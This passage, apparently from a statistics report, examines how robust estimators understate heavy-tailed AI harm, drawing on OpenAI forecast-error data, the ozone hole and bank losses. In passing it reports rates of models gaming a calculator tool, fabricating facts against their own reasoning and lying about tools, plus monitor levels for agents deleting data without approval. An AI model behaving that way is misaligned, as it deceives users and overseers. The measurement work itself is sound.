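The stabilised median and quartiles are more stable but less resistant to bad data. The breakdown point falls from 1/2 to 3/8 for the median and from 1/4 to 1/8 for each quartile. When eBACS runs a function seven times in a row, the first run is often slow because the processor has not yet loaded the code. One slow timing in seven is too few to break down the upper quartile but enough to affect its stabilised version.

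Stabilised quartiles can help with safety scores when harm is common. Suppose 24% of one model's responses to difficult prompts are harmful and score 1, 26% of another's do, and the rest score 0. The ordinary upper quartiles are 0 and 1, which makes two similar models look very different. When the harm rate p is between 1/8 and 3/8, the stabilised upper quartile is 4(p − 1/8), which gives 0.46 and 0.54 for these models.

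When the harm rate is below 12.5%, all three stabilised quartiles are 0, so the models with 200 and 2 harmful outputs still look identical. Bernstein also describes finer versions, which divide the data into eighths or sixteenths. With d divisions, the highest stabilised value leaves out the top 1/(2d) of the data, so it is 0 whenever the harm rate is below that fraction.

| Summary of yes/no data | Harm rates at which it is 0 |
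|---|---|
| Median | Below 50% |
| Upper quartile | Below 25% |
| Stabilised upper quartile | Up to 12.5% |
| Highest stabilised eighth | Up to 6.25% |
| Mean trimmed by 5% at each end | Up to 5% |
| Highest stabilised sixteenth | Up to 3.125% |

The procedure would need more than 50,000 divisions to respond to a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. Its highest value would then lose nearly all its robustness, because one bad score in 100,000 could distort it.

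Automated scores have the same problem, even though they are rarely exactly 0. If a toxicity classifier scores most harmless texts around 0.002, the median will be a small positive number. One model may have a median of 0.001 and another 0.003 only because the classifier scores their styles of harmless writing differently, even if the first model produces more dangerous outputs.

### When quantiles become informative again

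Quantiles are more useful when each prompt has its own estimated query risk. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests, so its median estimated query risk was above 0. For Olmo-3-7B the share was 17.9%, so all three quartiles were 0. By the rule of three, an estimate of 0 from 10,000 answers means only that the query risk is probably below 3 in 10,000.

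Quantiles suit query risks, which can span many orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms of the risks doesn't change which prompt is the median, but it can change which of two models has the higher average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) examines extreme quantiles of query risk for the same reason, but finds that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a query risk of one in 10,000, running each prompt once will produce ten harmful outputs on average.

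*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes another quantity with informative quantiles, the number of outputs a model generates for a prompt before the first unsafe one. If outputs are independent and the query risk is q, the median is about 0.69/q, or roughly 6,900 for a query risk of one in 10,000 and 690,000 for one in a million. In either case, ten sampled outputs would almost certainly all be safe, so the method has to predict the number from other prompts.

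Quantiles are also informative when computed on the severity of the harmful cases alone. The summary then has two parts, the harm rate and the distribution of severity given harm. If the severities of the first model's 200 harmful outputs followed the running example, their median would be about 1.59, with a 95% interval from about 1.45 to 1.76.

With only 2 harmful outputs, the developer should describe both, because the true median severity has just a 50% chance of lying between their severities. It takes at least six independent cases for even the full range of observed severities to contain the true median with 95% confidence.

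Severity given harm can mislead when it is reported without the harm rate. Suppose 150 of the first model's 200 harmful outputs are at severity level 1 and 50 are at level 4. A new filter then blocks 140 of the level 1 outputs. The median severity of the remaining cases rises from 1 to 4, although the model has become safer. The harm rate reflects the improvement, because it falls from 100 to 30 per 100,000. Separate rates for the two levels show that only mild cases declined, since level 4 outputs still occur 25 times per 100,000.

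Grading errors also become a much larger share of the data once the harmless outputs are excluded. If the true harm rate is 1 per 100,000 and a judge wrongly flags another 10 per 100,000, ten of every eleven flagged outputs are harmless. The measured harm rate and median severity then mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. A sample of 200,000 outputs would contain only about 22 flagged cases, though, so people could check them all before calculating either number.

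## How much harm does a robust estimator leave out?

Robust estimators discard the most severe cases or limit their influence, and in a heavy-tailed distribution those cases account for much of the harm. In the running example, the worst 5% of events cause 37% of the total harm, and a mean trimmed by 5% at each end excludes all of that 37%.

### Harm shares under a power law

To derive the share, rank the events from worst to mildest, and let u be the fraction of events at least as severe as a given one. Under a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and tail exponent α, that event has a severity of u^(−1/α). In the running example, an event on the edge of the worst 1% has a severity of 0.01^(−2/3), or 21.5. Integrating over the worst fraction p gives the harm those events contribute to the mean:

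∫₀^p u^(−1/α) du = p^(1 − 1/α) / (1 − 1/α).

With p = 1 this is the mean itself, 1/(1 − 1/α). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

share of total harm in the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α).

The formula needs a finite mean, so α must be above 1.

| Worst fraction of events | α = 3 | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| 5% | 14% | 22% | 37% | 61% |
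| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 32% |

If harm per event followed an exponential distribution with the same minimum and mean as the running example, the worst 5% of events would account for only 15% of the harm. The 5% trimmed mean would then be 2.78, only slightly below the true mean of 3.

A sample often makes the harm look less concentrated than it is. For example, 37% of samples of 1,000 events contain no severity above 100. In those samples, the worst 5% of events account for only about 30% of the harm on average.

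### What each estimator reports

The next table applies the formula to four estimators of the centre. The last column multiplies each value by 1,000, as a reader might to estimate the total harm from 1,000 events.

| Estimator | Value | Share of harm in the worst cases left out | Implied total for 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 0% | 3,000 |
| Mean trimmed by 5% at each end | 2.05 | 37% | 2,050 |
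| Interquartile mean | 1.67 | 63% | 1,670 |
| Median | 1.59 | 79% | 1,590 |

The trimmed mean understates the expected total by 32%. This is slightly less than the 37% in the third column because trimming also removes the mildest events.

Deleting outliers has a similar effect. The 10.5% of events above the upper fence account for 0.105^(1/3), or about 47%, of the harm. Deleting them and averaging the rest gives 1.77.

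A robust estimator can also miss a large deterioration. Suppose a product update makes the worst 5% of events ten times as severe and leaves the rest unchanged. The mean rises from 3.00 to 12.95, while the 5% trimmed mean, the interquartile mean and the median stay the same.

No standard correction factor converts a trimmed mean into a mean. The true mean is 1.46 times the 5% trimmed mean when α is 1.5, and 2.34 times when α is 1.2. Real data usually follow a power law only in the tail, if at all, so the analyst would have to estimate α from the severe events that trimming removes.

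A trimmed mean's narrow confidence interval can mislead readers who take it as an interval for average harm. With 1,000 events from the running example, the 95% margin of error is only about 0.11, so a typical interval runs from 1.94 to 2.16. That is a good interval for the trimmed mean, but it lies far below the true mean of 3.00.

### One dangerous prompt in a thousand

Bounded quantities can be just as concentrated. Suppose a developer has estimated the query risk of 1,000 prompts, all used equally often. The risk is one in a million for 990 of them, one in a thousand for nine, and three in ten for the last.

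The median and both quartiles are one in a million. The mean is

(990 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻³ + 0.3) / 1,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁴,

which is 310 times the median. If users run each prompt 10,000 times, the expected number of harmful outputs is about 3,100. The worst prompt produces 3,000 of them, or 97%, the next nine produce 90, and the other 990 produce about ten between them. Multiplying the median by the ten million runs would give a forecast of ten.

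Very light trimming doesn't help much. Removing one prompt (0.1%) from each end gives a trimmed mean of about 10⁻⁵, which is 31 times too low. Removing ten from each end gives 10⁻⁶ again.

A safety team that relies on the median can also prioritize the wrong work. Fixing the worst prompt would remove 97% of the expected harm but leave the median unchanged. Halving the risk of the 990 safest prompts would halve the median but remove only 0.16% of the expected harm.

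### A median forecast error of 1.5

OpenAI published a robust summary of this kind in June 2026, when it described how well it could forecast the misbehaviour of new models. The forecasts came from a method called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from conversations with the previous model, keep each conversation up to that message (the "prefix"), and have the new model write only the next reply.

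An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grader models count how many fall into each of 20 known categories. Eleven categories cover disallowed content and harmful responses to vulnerable users, and nine cover behaviour such as lying about tools. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for that category. After release, the same graders check the new model's real replies, so anyone with the data can compare the forecast with the outcome. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026.

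The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test. Williams and colleagues registered them before the release, then revised them in April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but the researchers had not yet looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

They measured each forecast by its symmetric multiplicative error,

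max(forecast/observed, observed/forecast),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1.5 as the median error over all the predictions.

This figure measures how far off a typical forecast was. For the published GPT-5.4 rates, half of the 20 forecasts were off by a factor of less than about 1.5. The largest error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 messages and the observed rate was 35.2. The previous model, GPT-5.2, had a rate of 11.0, so the forecast implied a more than sixfold fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

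The next table summarises the GPT-5.4 errors and those of a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate will stay where it was for GPT-5.2.

| Summary of the 20 errors | Deployment simulation | GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Upper quartile | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Maximum | 21 | 5 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Which method looks better depends on the summary statistic. The two medians are about equal, but the simulation does better on the upper quartile and interquartile mean, while the simpler forecast does better on the mean and maximum. One category, calculator hacking, accounts for the whole reversal. Without it, the simulation's mean error would be 1.6 and the simpler forecast's 2.0.

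A median over all 20 categories also gives rates that hardly moved the same weight as rates that changed a lot, although OpenAI considers large changes the most important to forecast. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The error measure itself doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates, since a forecast of half the true rate scores the same as a forecast of double. For GPT-5.4, the nine largest errors were all underestimates. This matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

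A ratio also doesn't measure how many cases a forecast missed. For "fabricated facts", in which the model presents information as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the forecast was 127.2 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 322.3. The forecast was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed 195 cases per 100,000, nearly six times the shortfall for calculator hacking.

### How OpenAI explained the large errors

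OpenAI disclosed the large errors as well as the median. Right after the headline figure, its announcement warns that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. It adds that even occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy, because a forecast of a sharp increase might reflect a flaw in the simulation. The paper names calculator hacking, gives both rates and says that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

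Williams and colleagues then looked for the cause by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as those of GPT-5.2. If s is the rate in the replay of its own conversations, then

forecast/observed = (forecast/s) × (s/observed).

The first ratio shows the effect of using an older model's conversations. The second keeps the model and the source of the conversations the same, so it shows how far the simulation differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the lack of realism must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was their sampling software, which differed from the production system. They have since changed it. Tools that depend on the outside world, such as web search, are also hard to reproduce.

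Chance cannot explain an error of 21. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 rests on about three simulated cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a check for such situations. If the simulated and real rates are equal, and the two samples contain k₁ and k₂ cases, about 90% of errors should be below

exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)).

The limit is 2.1 with ten cases in each sample and 1.08 with 1,000 in each. For calculator hacking, which has three simulated cases and about 246 real ones, it is 2.6.

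The same system card reports median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These come from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so they measure only how realistic the simulation is, not how accurate the forecasts are. The larger errors for disallowed content were mostly in rare categories and consistent with noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by noise. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since then.

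### Harms below the detection floor

A median forecast error covers only behaviours that someone has thought to count and that occur often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the floor for its experiments at one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. A billion messages would contain about 5,000 cases.

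The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 messages. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour that appears about 20 times on average in a sample of that size has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000 messages, or about one in 35,000. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic, but a behaviour at the floor of one in 200,000 would have appeared only three or four times, so the audit could have missed it.

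Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the bias. Oversampling would still not reveal a failure that arises only from a new ability if nobody used the older model in a way that triggers it. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial testing for rare and severe risks.

### When the robust summary is the better choice

Robust summaries are justified when the reader wants to know about a typical case. Of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, 17 had an error below the mean of 2.6, so the mean is a poor guide to how far off the next forecast is likely to be. The median of 1.5 and the upper quartile of 2.0 together are a better guide for someone judging a single forecast for an ordinary category. Similarly, a team that handles incidents one at a time can plan its ordinary day around the median severity, provided it plans separately for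 disasters.

A robust summary can also prevent a single mistake from deciding a comparison. In the GPT-5.4 study, for example, Williams and colleagues entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 when they registered their forecasts. The error made the simpler forecast, which relied on GPT-5.2's rates, look worse than it was.

The main test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, then averaged the difference between the two methods over the 20 categories. The simulation was ahead by 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ with the wrong entry, but the simpler forecast was ahead by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ once the entry was corrected. Counting the categories in which each method did better is more robust, because no category can contribute more than one win. The simulation won 12 of 20 before the correction and 11 after it. Neither average difference was statistically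 significant, so the mistake changed which method was ahead on average but not the formal conclusion.

The fabricated facts category still decides which average is better after the correction, and without it the simulation would be ahead again. The large value is now genuine, but an estimator that limits the effect of a typing error also limits the effect of a real failure. A count of wins, for example, gives the 195 missed cases per 100,000 no more weight than a trivial miss in another category.

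Severity scores can lead to the same kind of mistake. An OpenAI monitor rates coding agents' behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in synthetic tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4.

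Suppose a developer counted each level 4 flag as 50 times as bad as a level 3 flag, and the monitor then wrongly gave Astra one level 4 flag. Astra's weighted total would rise from 34 to 84, above Sol's 73, and the safer model would look worse. A plain count of flags at level 3 or above would rise only from 34 to 35.

The mistake would not affect the median or quartiles, but these are 0 for both models because the monitor flagged only about 14% of Astra's tasks and 20% of Sol's at any level.

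## Can an estimator resist bad data without discarding real extremes?

An estimate of harm should exclude grading mistakes and include real disasters. An estimator uses only the numbers, and in heavy-tailed data they are often not enough to tell the two apart.

Suppose severities follow the running example, in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−1.5), and a recording slip multiplies 1% of them by ten. For any x of 10 or more, the chance that a recorded severity exceeds x is

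0.99 · x^(−1.5) + 0.01 · (x/10)^(−1.5) = (0.99 + 0.32) · x^(−1.5),

where the 0.32 comes from the slips. About 24% of the records above x are therefore mistakes, whether x is 20 or 20,000. Under an exponential law with the same minimum and mean, mistakes would make up 99% of the records above 20. Treating a wild value as a probable error makes sense when tails are light. In a power-law tail, this kind of error is just as common among the moderately large values as among the largest. Someone has to go back to the transcript, the log or a second measurement to find out what happened.

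### The ozone hole and the discarded data

*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) traces a story that circulated among statisticians. According to the story, NASA's satellite data would have revealed the ozone hole first if the agency's software had not used robust procedures that suppressed unusually low readings. British scientists announced the discovery in May 1985.

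Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, told Pukelsheim that the software never discarded readings. It flagged those below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone overhead, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The flag was a fixed range check and did not use a median or trimmed mean.

The number of flags jumped in mid-1984, when the team processed the data from October 1983. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) says that the team found the anomaly within hours and analysed it within days. They then compared it with readings from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed a normal level of about 300 units. The station had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and in December the team submitted an abstract for a conference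 the following August. The British paper came out after they submitted the abstract but before the conference.

McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team's work, but the abstract supports them. Gavin Schmidt posted a copy of the abstract in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), where he blames the delay more on poor communication between research groups than on the software. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, was less forgiving in an interview quoted by a reader of Schmidt's article. He said that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data without telling anyone, though it had at least kept the data. NASA's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* (2002) still says that the team overlooked the flagged readings, which is hard to reconcile with the 1984 abstract.

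Because the software kept the flagged readings, the team could process them again with better settings. The jump in flags was the first sign of the hole, so analysts should track how many values a filter flags as well as the values that remain. The faulty reference measurement delayed the report more than the filter did. A human judgment used to overrule an AI grader can also be wrong.

### Trimming bank losses

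Banks face the same question with operational losses, which come from fraud, disasters and failures of systems or procedures. Chernobai and Rachev (2006), in *Applying Robust Methods to Operational Risk Modeling*, analysed 233 losses of more than $1 million from disasters and external fraud between 1980 and 2002. When they removed the largest 5%, or 12 losses, the mean fell from $103 million to $40 million, while the median fell only from $12.9 million to $11.4 million. These figures imply that the 12 losses made up 64% of the total, with the largest, at $6.4 billion, making up 27%.

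Chernobai and Rachev then fitted lognormal and Weibull distributions to the full and trimmed data and forecast the next year's losses. Without the 12 largest losses, the expected annual loss fell by 53% with the lognormal and 58% with the Weibull. The average loss in the worst 1% of years fell by 71% and 76%, respectively.

They argue that a few enormous losses distort the fit to all the others, and that an event seen once in 20 or 50 years may not belong in a routine forecast. But they recommend using the robust and classical results together. They compare trimming, which removes real disasters from the data, to a stress test, in which a bank adds hypothetical ones, because both show how much the results change.

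Used this way, trimming shows how much a forecast depends on 12 losses. Chernobai and Rachev go further and conclude that robust methods can prevent banks from overestimating the capital they need. But they don't indicate that any of the 12 losses were recorded wrongly, and banks hold capital to survive such losses.

A draft of the BIS's *Operational Risk* guidelines, which bank supervisors finalised in 2011, lets a bank use robust methods to calculate capital only if it can show that the methods don't understate tail risk. Yet the draft recommends the median or trimmed mean for expected losses, because the arithmetic mean is so sensitive to extremes. This is poor advice for anyone who needs the expected total, because the median and trimmed mean both understate it when losses are heavy-tailed.

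### Robust fitting of an extreme-value model

A different approach is to fit a model of the tail and limit the influence of points that deviate from it. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, argue that this is compatible with studying extremes, because a robust fit does not reduce the influence of large values that follow the pattern of the majority of the data.

The classical method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a pure power law above a threshold u, its estimate of the tail index is the average of log(xᵢ/u). Each value's influence grows only with its logarithm, so a misplaced decimal point that made one of 109 values ten times too large would raise the estimate by log(10)/109, or about 0.02. But the influence has no upper limit, and several errors can add up. In simulations by Dell'Aquila and Embrechts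 with 300 values from a power law, less than 1% contamination was enough to make a robust estimate more accurate than the classical one.

Their robust method gives each observation the weight

wᵢ = min(1, c/dᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how strongly the observation pulls on the parameters and c sets the limit. The analyst alternates between fitting the model and updating the weights until both settle. A correction term keeps the estimate on target when the model is right, even if the distribution is skewed.

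The correction distinguishes this method from simply leaving out the largest values, a practice that Ruckdeschel and Horbenko (2010), in *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models*, report is fairly popular with practitioners. If an analyst drops the worst 5% of events in the running example and fits a power law to the rest as if the sample were complete, the estimated α will be about 1.78 instead of 1.5, and the implied mean 2.28 instead of 3. Correcting for the missing events recovers α = 1.5 and the full mean, provided the power law continues into the part of the tail that the analyst dropped.

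Dell'Aquila and Embrechts show in another simulation that the points that don't fit aren't always the largest. They drew 95% of 300 values from a skewed distribution with a long right tail and 5% from a narrow cluster at the low end. The robust fit reduced the weight of the low cluster but not of the large values.

Their real example is a set of 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses of more than one million kroner from 1980 to 1990. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to the 109 losses above 10 million. They published only the parameters, but these also determine how large the rarest losses should be. If N of n losses exceed the threshold u, the fit implies that a share q of all losses exceed

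x = u + (σ/ξ) · [(N/(nq))^ξ − 1].

The last two columns of the table come from this formula, with N/n = 109/2,156.

| Fit | Tail index ξ | Scale σ (million kroner) | 1-in-1,000 loss (million kroner) | 1-in-10,000 loss (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.50 | 6.98 | 95 | 310 |
| Robust | 0.37 | 7.28 | 74 | 187 |

An insurer with about 196 losses a year would expect a 1-in-10,000 loss roughly once in 51 years. The classical estimate of that loss is 66% higher than the robust one, although the two estimates of the average loss above the threshold differ by only about 11% (24.0 and 21.6 million kroner).

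The difference of 0.13 between the tail indices is larger than sampling error would typically produce if the model were right. The classical estimate has a standard error of 0.13, but both estimates use the same 109 losses and share most of their sampling error. Dell’Aquila and Embrechts tuned the robust method to be about 95% efficient, so under the model the two estimates would typically differ by only about 0.03. That figure is a large-sample approximation, but the larger observed difference suggests that the biggest fires do not follow the curve that fits the others.

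The robust fit is not necessarily the better forecast, because it sharply reduces the weight of several of the largest losses, which Dell'Aquila and Embrechts do not suggest were errors. They say that analysts must use their knowledge of the data to decide how to treat such points, and must state the choice openly. An insurer that sets its reserves at 187 million kroner is assuming that the mismatch among the largest losses will not recur.

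Their claim that robust fits spare any extreme that conforms to the majority is also too strong. Under their own weighting rule, the pull dᵢ grows without limit as a loss grows, so a large enough loss gets a reduced weight even when it comes from the model. The correction offsets this only on average. Dupuis and Victoria-Feser (2006), in *A robust prediction error criterion for Pareto modelling of upper tails*, recognise a similar problem in another scheme, which always reduces the weight of the uppermost tail. They propose comparing each value with the size the model predicts for its rank. The largest of 109 losses should be very large, so it keeps its full weight under their rule unless it is much larger than predicted.

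This improves the test of fit, but a poor fit is still weak evidence of an error. The ozone hole was real, though it matched nothing in the earlier record. An AI system's first failure of a new kind could look just as out of place among hundreds of familiar failures, and a robust fit would then give less weight to the case the developer most needs to understand.

### Estimators that still aim at the mean

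Other researchers look for estimators that converge to the true mean but are less erratic than the sample mean. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys three: the median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and a form of trimmed mean.

To calculate the median-of-means, the analyst divides the data at random into k blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The ten sleep measurements with the misplaced decimal point might fall into the blocks (1.2, 2.4), (1.3, 0.0), (46, 1.0), (0.8, 1.8) and (1.4, 1.3). The block means are then 1.8, 0.65, 23.5, 1.3 and 1.35, so the estimate is 1.35, while the sample mean is 5.72. With the correct value of 4.6 in place of 46, the third block's mean would be 2.8 and the estimate would still be 1.35. The method limits the effect of the block with the large value but does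 not determine whether that value is an error.

Let σ be the standard deviation, k the number of blocks and m the number of values in each block. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block mean misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√m at most a quarter of the time. The median of the block means can miss by that much only if at least half the blocks do, and the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8). Keeping the risk of failure below one in a million takes 111 blocks, which gives a margin of about 21σ/√n for n values in total. For the sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 1,000σ/√n at the same risk. Lugosi and Mendelson call such estimators sub-Gaussian because their margins grow with the required confidence about as slowly as the sample mean's do on normal data.

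This argument holds only if the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite but the moment of order p is finite for some p between 1 and 2, the error of the median-of-means shrinks as n^(1/p − 1). For the running example, the rate is close to n^(−1/3), which is no faster than the sample mean's rate. The estimate also tends to be too low, because most blocks miss the rare events that contribute much of the mean. With 1,000 events in 20 blocks of 50, the estimate is typically about 2.6, while the true mean is 3.

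Catoni's estimator is the value θ that solves

Σᵢ ψ(a(xᵢ − θ)) = 0, with ψ(z) = log(1 + z + z²/2) for z ≥ 0 and ψ(−z) = −ψ(z).

If ψ(z) were z, the solution would be the sample mean. For small z, ψ(z) is close to z, so ordinary values count almost in full. A value at z = 100 counts as 8.5 and one at z = 1,000 as 13.1, so the influence of an extreme value keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The breakdown point is still 0, though it would take an extremely large error to distort the estimate much.

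The constant a sets where the discounting begins. For a failure probability of δ, a good choice is √(2 log(2/δ)/(nσ²)), which gives a margin of about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). At 95% confidence the margin is 2.7σ/√n, compared with 1.96σ/√n under normal theory. To choose a, the analyst has to know σ or an upper bound on it. *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) notes that the median-of-means has the advantage of needing no prior knowledge of the distribution. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) extends the method to estimating many means from the same data.

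The trimmed mean can also converge to the true mean if the trimmed share shrinks as the sample grows, as it does when an analyst always removes ten values from each end. By the formula for harm shares, the worst ten events in the running example account for about 22% of the harm in a sample of 1,000, but only 4.6% in a sample of 100,000. When the variance is finite, the number of values to remove is in theory proportional to log(1/δ) and does not depend on the sample size n.

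All the guarantees depend on the unknown standard deviation σ. Bahadur and Savage's theorem shows that the analyst can't turn them into a confidence interval without assuming a bound on the tail.

As the sample grows, a fixed number of blocks or trimmed values protects against a smaller share of errors. The median-of-means with 20 blocks can withstand nine wild values, and a mean trimmed by ten values at each end can withstand ten, at any sample size. An analyst who expects a constant share of errors must increase the number of blocks or trimmed values in proportion to the sample size, which discards real extremes too.

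No estimator can avoid this conflict. Suppose a share ε of the recorded severities equals σ/√ε and the rest are 0. The true mean is σ√ε if the large values are real and 0 if they are contamination. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least σ√ε/2 in one of them, and more data of the same kind will not help. With ε = 1%, this unavoidable error is a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is half the mean if the large values are real.

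### What happens with rare yes/no harms

Suppose a developer tests 100,000 outputs, the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, and an analyst splits the outputs into 20 blocks of 5,000. Each block contains an average of 0.5 harmful outputs and has a 61% chance of containing none. The median-of-means is 0 whenever at least 11 blocks contain none, which happens 77% of the time. It equals the true rate about 11% of the time, and otherwise it is at least double the true rate.

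This result is consistent with the guarantee. The standard deviation is about 0.01, so the margin 2σ/√m is 2.8 per 10,000, and an estimate of 0 is well within that distance of the true rate. The guarantee is too loose to be useful here. The median-of-means will usually be 0 if the average block contains fewer than 0.69 harmful outputs, so with 20 blocks, a test needs at least about 14 harmful outputs for the estimate to usually be above 0.

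Trimming ten values from each end gives 0 whenever the sample contains ten or fewer harmful outputs, which has a 58% chance of happening in this example. Catoni's estimator does better, giving about 9.3 per 100,000 for a sample with exactly ten harmful outputs when the analyst uses the true σ and a failure probability of 5%. But the analyst can't know σ for a yes/no harm without knowing the harm rate. With the safe upper bound of σ = 1/2, Catoni's estimator gives practically the same result as the sample mean.

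For yes/no harms, the analyst might as well use the sample mean with an exact interval, which for ten harmful outputs in 100,000 runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. The main danger is a judge that makes the same kind of mistake throughout the data. Dividing the outputs into blocks doesn't help, because every block contains similar errors.

### Flag, inspect and publish both results

The practical solution is Tukey's two-step procedure, in which robust methods identify the doubtful cases and people then inspect them. AI developers are better placed to inspect such cases than the ozone team was, because they can usually read the conversation or agent log behind a score.

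A developer should set the rule for flagging possible errors before seeing the results, because they may be tempted to look for errors only among the cases that make a model look bad. The rule can be robust, for example by flagging values that are far from the median or that get a low weight in a robust fit. The data set should keep the raw values and the reason for each correction.

Checking only the flagged cases introduces its own bias. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 80 of them plus 30 harmless ones. The raw count of 110 is 10% too high, but removing the 30 false alarms leaves 80, which is 20% too low. Reviewers therefore also need to check some outputs that the judge did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of these would have only an 18% chance of including any of the 20 missed cases, so it is better to sample more heavily from outputs that scored just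 below the threshold and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

If the inspection shows that a value is wrong, the developer can correct it, but a real extreme should stay in the data however badly it fits the rest. When cases remain unresolved, for instance because the log is incomplete, the developer should publish the result with and without them. Under the BIS draft, banks should similarly give outliers special treatment only in exceptional cases, justify and document the decision, and estimate their capital needs with and without the treatment.

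If the two results lead to the same decision, the doubtful cases don't matter much. Otherwise, readers need a description of each doubtful case, because the choice of estimator can't show whether it was real.

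## What do tail measures add, and how well can they be estimated?

Once a developer has checked the doubtful cases, the remaining extremes belong in the result. The usual ways to report them are a high quantile, CVaR, an exceedance probability and the maximum. These measures describe the worst outcomes directly, but they depend on few cases, so they are harder to estimate than a median or a trimmed mean.

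### Four measures of one tail

A high quantile marks where the worst cases begin. The 99th percentile is the severity that 1% of cases exceed. In the running example, where the chance of exceeding x is x^(−1.5), it is 0.01^(−2/3), or about 21.5. Banks call a high quantile of their losses "value at risk".

CVaR is the average severity beyond such a point. If q(u) is the severity that a share u of cases exceeds, the CVaR of the worst fraction s is

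(1/s) ∫₀^s q(u) du.

For a power law with α above 1, the mean of all values above a given quantile is α/(α − 1) times that quantile. With α = 1.5 the factor is 3, so if the 99th percentile of severity is 21.54, the worst 1% of events have an average severity of 64.6.

An exceedance probability is the chance that an event reaches a severity the analyst has chosen in advance. In the running example, the chance that an event reaches 1,000 is about 3 in 100,000. This measure suits readers who already know what level of harm they could not tolerate.

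The maximum is the worst case found. The probability that all n events stay below x is (1 − x^(−1.5))^n. Setting this to one half gives a median maximum of about (n/0.69)^(2/3). The table compares the running example with an exponential law that has the same minimum and mean.

| Measure | Running example | Exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 21.5 | 10.2 |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 64.6 | 12.2 |
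| Chance of exceeding 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3 in 10²² |
| Typical maximum of 1,000 events | 128 | 15.6 |
| Typical maximum of a million events | 12,800 | 29.4 |

When the number of events grows a thousandfold, the typical maximum less than doubles under the exponential law but grows 100-fold in the running example. A developer who ran a million tests would therefore report a far higher maximum than one who ran a thousand tests on the same system, and would look worse for having tested more. To make the figures comparable, the first developer could split the million results at random into groups of 1,000 and report the median of the groups' maxima.

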